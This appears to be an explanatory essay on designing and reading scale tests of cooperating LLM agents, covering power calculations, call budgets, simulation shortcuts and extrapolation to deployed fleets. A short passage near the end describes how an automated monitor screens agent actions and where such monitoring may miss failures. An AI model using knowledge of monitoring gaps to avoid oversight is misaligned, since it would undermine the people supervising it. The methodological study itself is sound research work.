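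The limit on visible history has to cover every part of the prompt. Agents in the simulated company see their old messages, actions and private notes in separate lists. If the experimenter shortens only the list of actions, an agent can still read about an early refusal in its notes.

A fourth set could omit the total number of rounds from the prompt to test whether knowing when the episode ends matters. This would also make the experiment cheaper, as the cost example below shows.

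### Keep some sizes unseen

Developers often revise a prompt until the agents do well. If they try every group size while revising, the instructions may suit only those sizes. "Take 10 fish" is an extreme example, which works perfectly for the five agents it was written for.

The experimenter should therefore tune the prompt on some cells and keep others for a final test. In the grid above, groups of 5 and 10 playing 10 or 20 rounds could be used for tuning, and every cell with 20 agents or 40 rounds kept for the final test. Adding an intermediate size to the final test, such as seven agents, would check whether the prompt has been fitted only to groups of 5 and 10.

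Each unseen size can serve as a held-out test only once. If the developer looks at the results for 20 agents and then rewrites the prompt, the next test needs a different size.

### How many runs does each cell need?

The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between runs. For ten DeepSeek-R1 agents over 20 rounds, Yadav and colleagues report 84.4 ± 31.4 tasks from five runs. If this is a 95% t interval, the usual choice for a small sample, the standard deviation is 31.4 × √5 / 2.776, where 2.776 is the critical value for five runs. That gives about 25 tasks, or 12.4% of the 204-task ceiling.

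Suppose the aim is to detect a true drop of δ points between two cells. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that four out of five such experiments would find a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The approximate number of runs in each cell is

runs = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / δ²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations in the two cells. The factor 7.85 reflects the chosen significance level and power. With 12.4 points in both cells and a drop of 10 points, the formula gives 24 runs. Estimating the standard deviation from the data adds about one more, for a total of 25.

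The table repeats the calculation for five models, assuming that the larger setting is as variable as the ten-agent one.

| Model | Margin over five runs, in tasks | Standard deviation, in points | Runs per cell for a 10-point drop | Runs per cell for a 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | ± 2.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ± 9.6 | 3.8 | 4 | 10 |
| o3-mini | ± 17.3 | 6.8 | 9 | 31 |
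| DeepSeek-R1 | ± 31.4 | 12.4 | 25 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | ± 33.7 | 13.3 | 29 | 112 |

For the noisier models, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Five runs are enough to detect a 10-point drop only when the standard deviation is below about 5 points, which is true of only two of these five models.

These figures are rough, because five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For DeepSeek-R1, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 73 tasks, which would require 10 to 200 runs per cell. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, likewise warns that run counts estimated from six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude. It also recommends estimating the variation separately for each setting.

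Using the other published result for DeepSeek-R1 in the same setting, 93.5 ± 8.7 tasks, could greatly change the number of runs needed. If that result came from five runs, its margin would imply a standard deviation of only 7 tasks, and three runs per cell would be enough. But it probably came from a different number of runs, because five whole numbers cannot average 93.5.

A sensible procedure is to start with about ten pilot runs in the smallest and largest cells and use them to calculate the final number of runs. The number required could be anywhere from half to about three times that estimate, so planning for more runs is safer. The experimenter should fix the final number before comparing the cells, because stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant produces too many false positives.

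Other benchmarks are a poor guide to how many runs are needed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), agents' benchmark scores had a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, and nine runs were enough to detect a 2-point improvement. DeepSeek-R1's results in the simulated company varied about eight times as much, so detecting a 2-point difference there would take almost 70 times as many runs.

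Strategic games can be noisy too. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in five two-player games. The share of differences between models that it could detect levelled off only at about 150 repetitions. However, each repetition was a single round, so it took far less compute than a full episode and gave less information.

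Extra rounds cannot replace extra runs when agents remember earlier rounds, because one early refusal can affect everything that follows. The whole episode then counts as one observation. In some of their experiments, Mammadli and colleagues played 300 rounds in a single run, but they showed the models only the current round, so the models had no memory of earlier ones.

The choice of outcome also affects how many runs are needed. If the test records only whether the fish pool survived, detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40% takes nearly 400 runs per cell. A graded measure, such as the total catch or the number of fish left, usually needs far fewer because it also distinguishes a narrow failure from an immediate one.

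### What would a small grid cost?

Each agent needs one model call per round, so the number of calls is N × T × runs. The table shows the calls needed for one run of each cell.

| Agents | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 20 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

One run of all nine cells takes 2,450 calls, so 25 runs take 61,250. The largest cell accounts for a third of these calls, and it would account for a larger share of the cost because prompts usually grow with the number of agents and rounds. Adding both versions of the automation test to every cell would triple the total to 183,750 calls for a single model.

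Not telling agents when the episode will end saves the most calls. An agent that doesn't know the length behaves the same in the first ten rounds whether the episode lasts 10 rounds or 40, so each 40-round run also provides a 10-round and a 20-round result. Running only the 40-round episodes for the three group sizes takes 35,000 calls instead of 61,250. The three results from each run are not independent, so the analysis has to compare lengths within each run. Tests of announced endings still need separate runs for each length.

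The automation test can skip the middle group size at first. Running both versions with 5 and 20 agents for 40 rounds adds 50,000 calls, for a total of 85,000, which is less than half the number in the complete design. If the cause of failure differs between the two sizes, the experimenter can add groups of 10 to find where it changes.

A test can also save calls by doing more runs in the cells where each run takes fewer calls. One run of the largest cell takes as many calls as 16 runs of the smallest. If results vary equally in both, comparing them at a given precision takes the fewest calls when the smallest cell is run four times as often. For example, 64 small runs and 16 large ones take 16,000 calls and give a slightly more precise comparison than 25 of each, which take 21,250.

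Detecting a joint effect of agent count (N) and episode length (T) takes more runs than detecting a simple drop, because the experimenter has to compare the loss from longer episodes in small groups with the loss in large groups. This comparison involves four cells instead of two, so with separate runs for each cell, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 50 runs per cell. Running only the four corners of the grid would then take 62,500 calls, about the same as 25 runs in all nine cells. The middle cells do not improve this estimate, but they show where a loss begins.

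A cheaper model is a poor substitute for the one being studied, because the results would apply only to the cheaper model. It is still useful for finding bugs in the environment before the real runs begin.

### Three ways to simulate large groups

The number of model calls in a live test grows quickly. One 20-round game with 256 agents takes 5,120 calls, and 25 runs take 128,000. Researchers have tried three methods that need fewer calls, all of which query the model in advance and then simulate the group without it.

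| Method | What the model supplies | What the simulation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies written as code | A program that chooses each move | Conversation, changes of strategy during play, and mistakes in reading a long prompt |
| Extracted response probabilities | The probability of each choice for every possible memory | Long memories and free conversation |
| Fitted simulators | Example decisions, which the researcher summarises in a simple formula | Differences between agents and details that the formula does not include |

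Willis and colleagues used the first method. Their 9,216 programs took two model calls each, about 18,400 in total. Fewer than four live games with 256 agents would have required as many calls. They could then replay groups of programs as often as they liked.

They chose this method partly to separate strategic reasoning from the ability to read a prompt. This makes the programs useful for studying incentives but not overload, because a program processes a count of 255 other players as easily as a count of three. The programs can still respond to what others do, but only through rules the model wrote in advance.

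Flint and colleagues used the second method for the naming game. An agent can remember up to five encounters, each with four possible outcomes because each of the two agents chooses one of two words. That gives 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one.

This method becomes impractical when agents have more choices or longer memories. Three words instead of two would give 66,430 possible memories, and two words with ten past encounters would give about 1.4 million. The recorded probabilities also depend on temperature. A word with a 60% chance at a temperature of 1 has a 69% chance at 0.5, so the extraction must use the same temperature as the live agents.

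The main simulations also assumed that all agents run on the same model and that any two can meet. Flint and colleagues ran a separate test in which agents, unlike in the main simulations, gave short reasons for their choices. Group size had similar effects, but the extra cost limited the range of sizes they could test.

### When does a fitted simulator work?

Itkin's method is the most flexible of the three but requires the strongest assumptions. He asks a model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to them, and then uses the formula in place of every agent. For EconAgent, 6,000 decisions cost $0.67.

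According to Itkin's analysis, the formula's accuracy depends mainly on what each agent sees. If all agents respond to the same number, such as an inflation rate, their variations average out and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the error. If agents respond to different information in separate communities, the error stops shrinking unless the formula represents those communities. If they respond only to their neighbours, the error depends on the network and may grow with N.

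Averaging also fails when agents' behavior changes abruptly at a threshold, as it could easily do under overload. Suppose an agent answers every request when it receives ten or fewer and none when it receives more. If half the agents receive 4 requests and half receive 14, the average is 9. A simulator based on the average agent would predict that every agent helps, but only half do.

Small errors may also accumulate over rounds. If the simulator adds an error of at most ε per round, and an existing error is multiplied by at most L from one round to the next, the total error after T rounds is at most

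ε × (L<sup>T</sup> − 1) / (L − 1)

or εT when L = 1. With ε = 0.01 and T = 40, the limit is about 0.10 for L = 0.9, 0.40 for L = 1 and 4.4 for L = 1.1. The last value gives no useful guarantee for a share of the ceiling, which normally lies between 0 and 1. After ten rounds, the same L gives a limit of only 0.16.

In the fish pool, a shortfall doubles each round (L = 2), so a catch of 51 fish instead of 50 soon empties it. A simulator that was wrong by one fish per round would miss that collapse. Fitted simulators are least reliable when small differences grow, which is often how cooperation breaks down.

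Itkin reports failures as well as successes. For TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, his formula captured how agents traded but did not initially reproduce the original simulation's extreme price changes. They appeared only when he increased how strongly trades moved prices, which he could not have inferred from the agents' decisions. In the published results for Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents, 13 agents heard about a party. Itkin's figure ranged from about 7 to 19, depending on how many acquaintances he assumed each agent had.

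His work is a single-author preprint, and most of the simulations use decisions from one DeepSeek model. It gives useful reasons to expect a simulator to work or fail, but a simulator still needs to be checked against live agents.

### Check the simulation against live agents

The first check is whether a simulated agent makes the same choices as a live one. Willis and colleagues, whose strategies are written as code, ran every program on all 5,461 possible histories of other players' moves in a four-player game of up to seven rounds. An experimenter could give a live model a few hundred of these histories and compare its moves with those of its programs.

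To check extracted probabilities in the same way, the experimenter lets the model answer freely many times for each of a sample of memories and compares its choices with the probabilities. If the experimenter tests 100 memories at the 5% level, about five will appear to differ by chance even when the extraction is perfect. Flint and colleagues report that their extracted probabilities agreed with freely generated answers. A fitted simulator should be checked against decisions that were not used to fit its formula.

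The second check compares whole groups, because a simulator that closely matches individual choices can still go wrong when small differences grow as agents interact. The experimenter can build the simulator, record its predictions for 5, 10 and 20 agents, and then run live groups of those sizes. The comparison should include the average result, the variation between runs and the change over time. A simulator that gets the average right but never produces a collapsed run is not suitable for studying brittleness.

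The number of live runs limits how closely the live and simulated averages can be shown to agree. With 25 live runs and a standard deviation of 12.4 points, the live average is uncertain by about 5 points either way, even if the simulated average is exact. Finding no significant difference after five live runs would be weak evidence of agreement.

Agreement at small sizes is most reassuring when an agent's prompt does not change with group size, as in the naming game. In the simulated company, prompts grow with the group, so agents may start making errors that never occurred in the small groups used for checking. A few live runs at a larger size can catch such errors. One 20-round run with 64 agents takes 1,280 calls, which is feasible even when a full set of 25 runs is not.

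## How should the results of such a test be read?

When a group scores lower at a larger scale, the cause may be the measurement, the task or the agents' strategy, and only the strategy can be brittle. It makes sense to check them in that order, because measurement errors are the easiest to find. Even if the checks point to the agents' strategy, the lower score is weak evidence about a deployed system with thousands of agents, unless that system has the same weakness.

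### Seven checks, in order

The first five checks need only the rules, the recorded runs and a script. The last two need new runs with LLM agents.

1. Does the metric have the same definition in every cell? If not, recalculate it from the raw totals. In the simulated company, "pipeline efficiency" changed its meaning between ten agents and twenty.
2. Did the reference policy's score change too? If so, the rules of the task explain at least part of the change.
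3. Is the change larger than the variation between runs? If not, the experimenter needs more runs before looking for an explanation.
4. Is the scoring all-or-nothing? If so, score the runs again with partial credit.
5. Did the incentive or the available time change? If so, the strategy may not be the cause of the loss.
6. Does the loss lie in cooperation or in competence?
7. Does the group recover when the experimenter removes the suspected cause?

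### Comparing agents with a script and with people

The reference policy can also correct measures other than total output, such as message counts. In Yadav and colleagues' comparison of ten and twenty agents, Claude Sonnet 4 sent 69% more messages per completed task with twenty. The reference policy's messages per task rose by 49%, from 7.7 to 11.5, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's rose by only 39%. The reference policy is a script, so a long prompt cannot confuse it. Much of the increase may therefore come from the rules, which makes the message counts weaker evidence of overload.

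People can provide a second comparison. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) tested both people and LLMs in a guessing game where players received feedback only on the group as a whole. Both did worse in larger groups, which suggests that the task became harder. LLM groups often declined more, and the recorded guesses suggest this was because no LLM agent kept the same guess for a whole game. Some people did, and more of them did so in larger groups, which left fewer players to coordinate. Many LLM agents kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the answer.

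An experimenter could test this explanation by making some LLM agents repeat their first guess. If the larger groups then caught up with the smaller ones, constant switching would be the likely cause.

### Cooperation or competence?

The automation test is the most direct way to separate the two. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses a different control. It pairs agents on tasks that one agent can solve alone, so when a pair fails, the task was not too hard for the model. But the study traces failures to a chain of errors that starts with agents making up facts neither had stated, which is a competence failure rather than unwillingness to help.

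The same control works across group sizes. The experimenter gives one agent all the information from the five-agent version of a task, then all the information from the twenty-agent version. If the agent solves both equally well, the larger group's drop in performance came from working together.

Detailed records can also show which step failed. For every attempt to collect a resource, Yang and colleagues recorded whether the agents were in the right place at the right time and had completed the required earlier steps. These records narrow down the cause of a failure but don't establish whether an agent was willing to cooperate, because an agent that arrives too late may have misjudged the timing or put its own work first.

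### When does removing a cause prove anything?

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to rule out long prompts as the reason larger teams do worse. With context length held fixed, teams running on Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.78% on abstract algebra questions with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. The paper concludes that coordination overhead causes the decline.

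These percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the decline from four agents to eight may be a difference of four questions. Even if the eight-agent team missed four questions that the four-agent team got right, and the reverse never happened, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. Picking the best of several team sizes as the peak also makes a later decline likely, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

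The paper reports the same rise and fall with another model and another team structure, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. But ruling out long prompts as the cause doesn't show which of the other possible causes is responsible.

A remedy also has to be tested at the baseline. Suppose a group scores 80% at the baseline and 50% at the larger scale, and a new instruction raises the larger-scale score to 65%. If the instruction also raises the baseline to 95%, the gap is still 30 points, and the instruction has helped without removing the cause of the loss. If the baseline stays at 80%, the gap has halved. The instructions that raised DeepSeek-R1's output by 78% with ten agents would count as a remedy for scale only if they increased its share of the ceiling more with twenty agents than with ten.

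### What different patterns can mean

The shape of a change rules out some explanations but usually leaves several. The table lists a further run that would help tell them apart.

| Observed pattern | Explanations it leaves open | Further run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | A steady error rate, a weaker incentive or a longer prompt | Restore the baseline incentive in the largest group, then the baseline prompt length. A decline due to steady errors would survive both changes. |
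| Sudden threshold | A strategy that suits only small groups, overloaded agents or a limit in the task | Run the reference policy on both sides of the drop to find a task limit. Then give agents on both sides the same number of visible requests. If the drop remains, overload is unlikely. |
| Rising variance between runs | Early accidents that decide the outcome, mistakes throughout the episode or too few runs | Save several runs after a few rounds and continue each one many times. If continuations from the same point end alike, the early rounds decided the result. |
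| Stalled total output | A fixed ceiling, too little help from others or failure to use that help | Run the reference policy at both sizes to check the ceiling. Then let it replace half the agents. If the remaining LLM agents recover, they had lacked help. |
| Recovery with more rounds | Agents that learn, a task that needs more time or a fixed loss at the end that matters less in a longer episode | Hide the end of the episode and compare output with the reference policy's in each round. If agents gain on the script in later rounds, they probably learned. |

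Averages can hide rising variance. An average of 50% could come from runs that all score about 50%, or from runs where half score 90% and half score 10%. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) suggests how larger groups might become less predictable. It reports that claims which attract early responses attract a disproportionate share of later ones, and that this effect strengthens as groups grow. If the favoured claim is right in some runs and wrong in others, groups with the same setup could end with very different scores.

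If total output stalls as agents are added, the added agents may be doing nothing. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, can test this. It is 0 when all agents complete the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one agent completes them all. If half the agents were idle, it would be at least 0.5. Yadav and colleagues report 0.141 ± 0.095 for DeepSeek-R1's groups of twenty, so the stall was not caused by half the agents being idle. Most of the twenty must have completed fewer tasks each than agents in smaller groups.

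### An invented example with two sizes and two lengths

Suppose an experimenter tests a strategy in four cells and finds the following shares of the ceiling. All the numbers are invented.

| Agents | 10 rounds | 40 rounds | Loss from more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| 20 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Loss from more agents | 10 points | 42 points | |

A study that changed only the number of agents would find a loss of 10 points, and one that changed only the number of rounds would find a loss of 8. If the two losses simply added up, the share for 20 agents over 40 rounds would be 62%. The actual share is 30%, so 32 of the 50 points lost come from increasing both together, an effect that neither study would find. Multiplying the proportions kept, instead of adding the losses, predicts 63% (80% × 0.875 × 0.9).

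The joint effect is estimated from four cells, so if all four are equally variable, its margin of error is twice that of a single cell. Five runs of DeepSeek-R1 gave a margin of 15.4 points, so the joint effect's margin would be 30.8 points, which an effect of 32 points would barely exceed.

A large joint effect can appear even if agents behave the same way in the largest cell as in the others. Suppose agents make occasional mistakes, so that each turn an agent takes lowers the group's share by the same small proportion. The smallest cell has 50 turns, the two middle cells have 200 each, and the largest has 800. The 150 extra turns multiplied the share by 0.875 in one middle cell and 0.9 in the other. The largest cell has 750 extra turns, five times as many, so the factor would apply five times, which predicts a share between 41% and 47%. Steady mistakes could therefore explain 15 to 21 points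 of the joint effect, but the other 11 to 17 points need another explanation.

If agents don't know when the episode will end, the first ten rounds of a long run should resemble a short run. Twenty agents would then reach 70% in those rounds. Assuming the ceiling is the same in every round, an average of 30% over all 40 rounds means they reach only about 17% in the last 30, while five agents would still reach about 69% in the last 30. The experimenter should therefore look at what happens to the larger group after round 10.

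One possible cause is the growing record of messages in each prompt, which reaches 760 in the largest cell if every teammate sends one per round. The next run could keep that cell's 20 agents and 40 rounds but show each agent only the last ten rounds, which is at most 190 messages. If the share then rises to about 60%, the long record caused most of the joint effect. If it stays near 30%, the record is probably not the main cause.

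### From a test to a deployed system

Most studies with live agents use between 2 and 100 of them, usually copies of one model. Some companies already run far more. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented figures on the company's own use of AI agents. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Going from 5 agents to 100 takes a little over four doublings, and reaching 30,000 takes about eight more.

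However, the 30,000 agents running at once may not all interact with each other. They could be 10,000 separate teams of three, for which a test with three agents would be more relevant than a test with 100. Episode length is just as hard to infer. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or over 33,000 for each of the 30,000 running at once, but these may be spread across many short jobs.

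Some mechanisms do not depend on the test environment, which supports extrapolating from the results. Deployed agents also work from prompts, so more partners can mean more text to read. Copies of one model are likely to share errors wherever they run, and splitting a reward among more agents gives each a smaller share.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence that comparisons between designs carry over to new cases. Their model picked the best team structure in 87% of held-out configurations but explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates. A test may therefore show which of two designs will do better, but not how well either will do. Their main experiment used small teams, so this result is not evidence about thousands of agents.

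A deployed system, however, may be organised very differently. Suppose 30,000 agents work in teams of ten, each with a leader, and the leaders are grouped in the same way up to a single agent at the top. No agent then deals with more than 11 others. Small tests would be informative about each team, but information from the bottom would pass through five levels of leaders. If each level passes it on correctly 98% of the time, about 90% arrives intact. The effect of scale would then come from the number of levels.

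Checking also changes how far errors spread. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when an orchestrator checked the work. Tools can remove the need for some cooperation. In the simulated company, a shared database would give every agent the figures it needed, so no agent would have to answer requests for them. Mixing models might reduce shared errors, but in the fish pool, a few agents with a weaker model were enough to ruin a group.

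Human supervision is another difference. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was not fully autonomous in any part of the research and development work that the company measured. An automated monitor screened every action on the platform and blocked about one in 47,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to people. These checks target threats and harmful behaviour that develops across several agents. They may miss an agent that ignores a colleague's request, although the people directing the work could notice the delay.

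A failure in a bare test may thus disappear in a better-organised system, though fixing it may take more than a new prompt. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an analysis of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, in which simple prompt changes were not enough and the failures required deeper changes to the system. A different structure might therefore help even if an added instruction doesn't.

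Passing a test doesn't prove that larger groups are safe either, because a threshold may lie just beyond the largest group tested. Even at the tested size, a group with an 11% chance of collapse per run would show no collapses in 25 runs about 5% of the time. A company running 1,000 such groups would see about 110 collapse.

A developer can get closer to an answer by running the same grid on a small part of the real system, first with its leaders, tools and monitors in place, and then removing these one at a time. If cooperation fails only without the leaders, the bare test found a failure that the leaders normally prevent, and it could return whenever a leader stops working properly.
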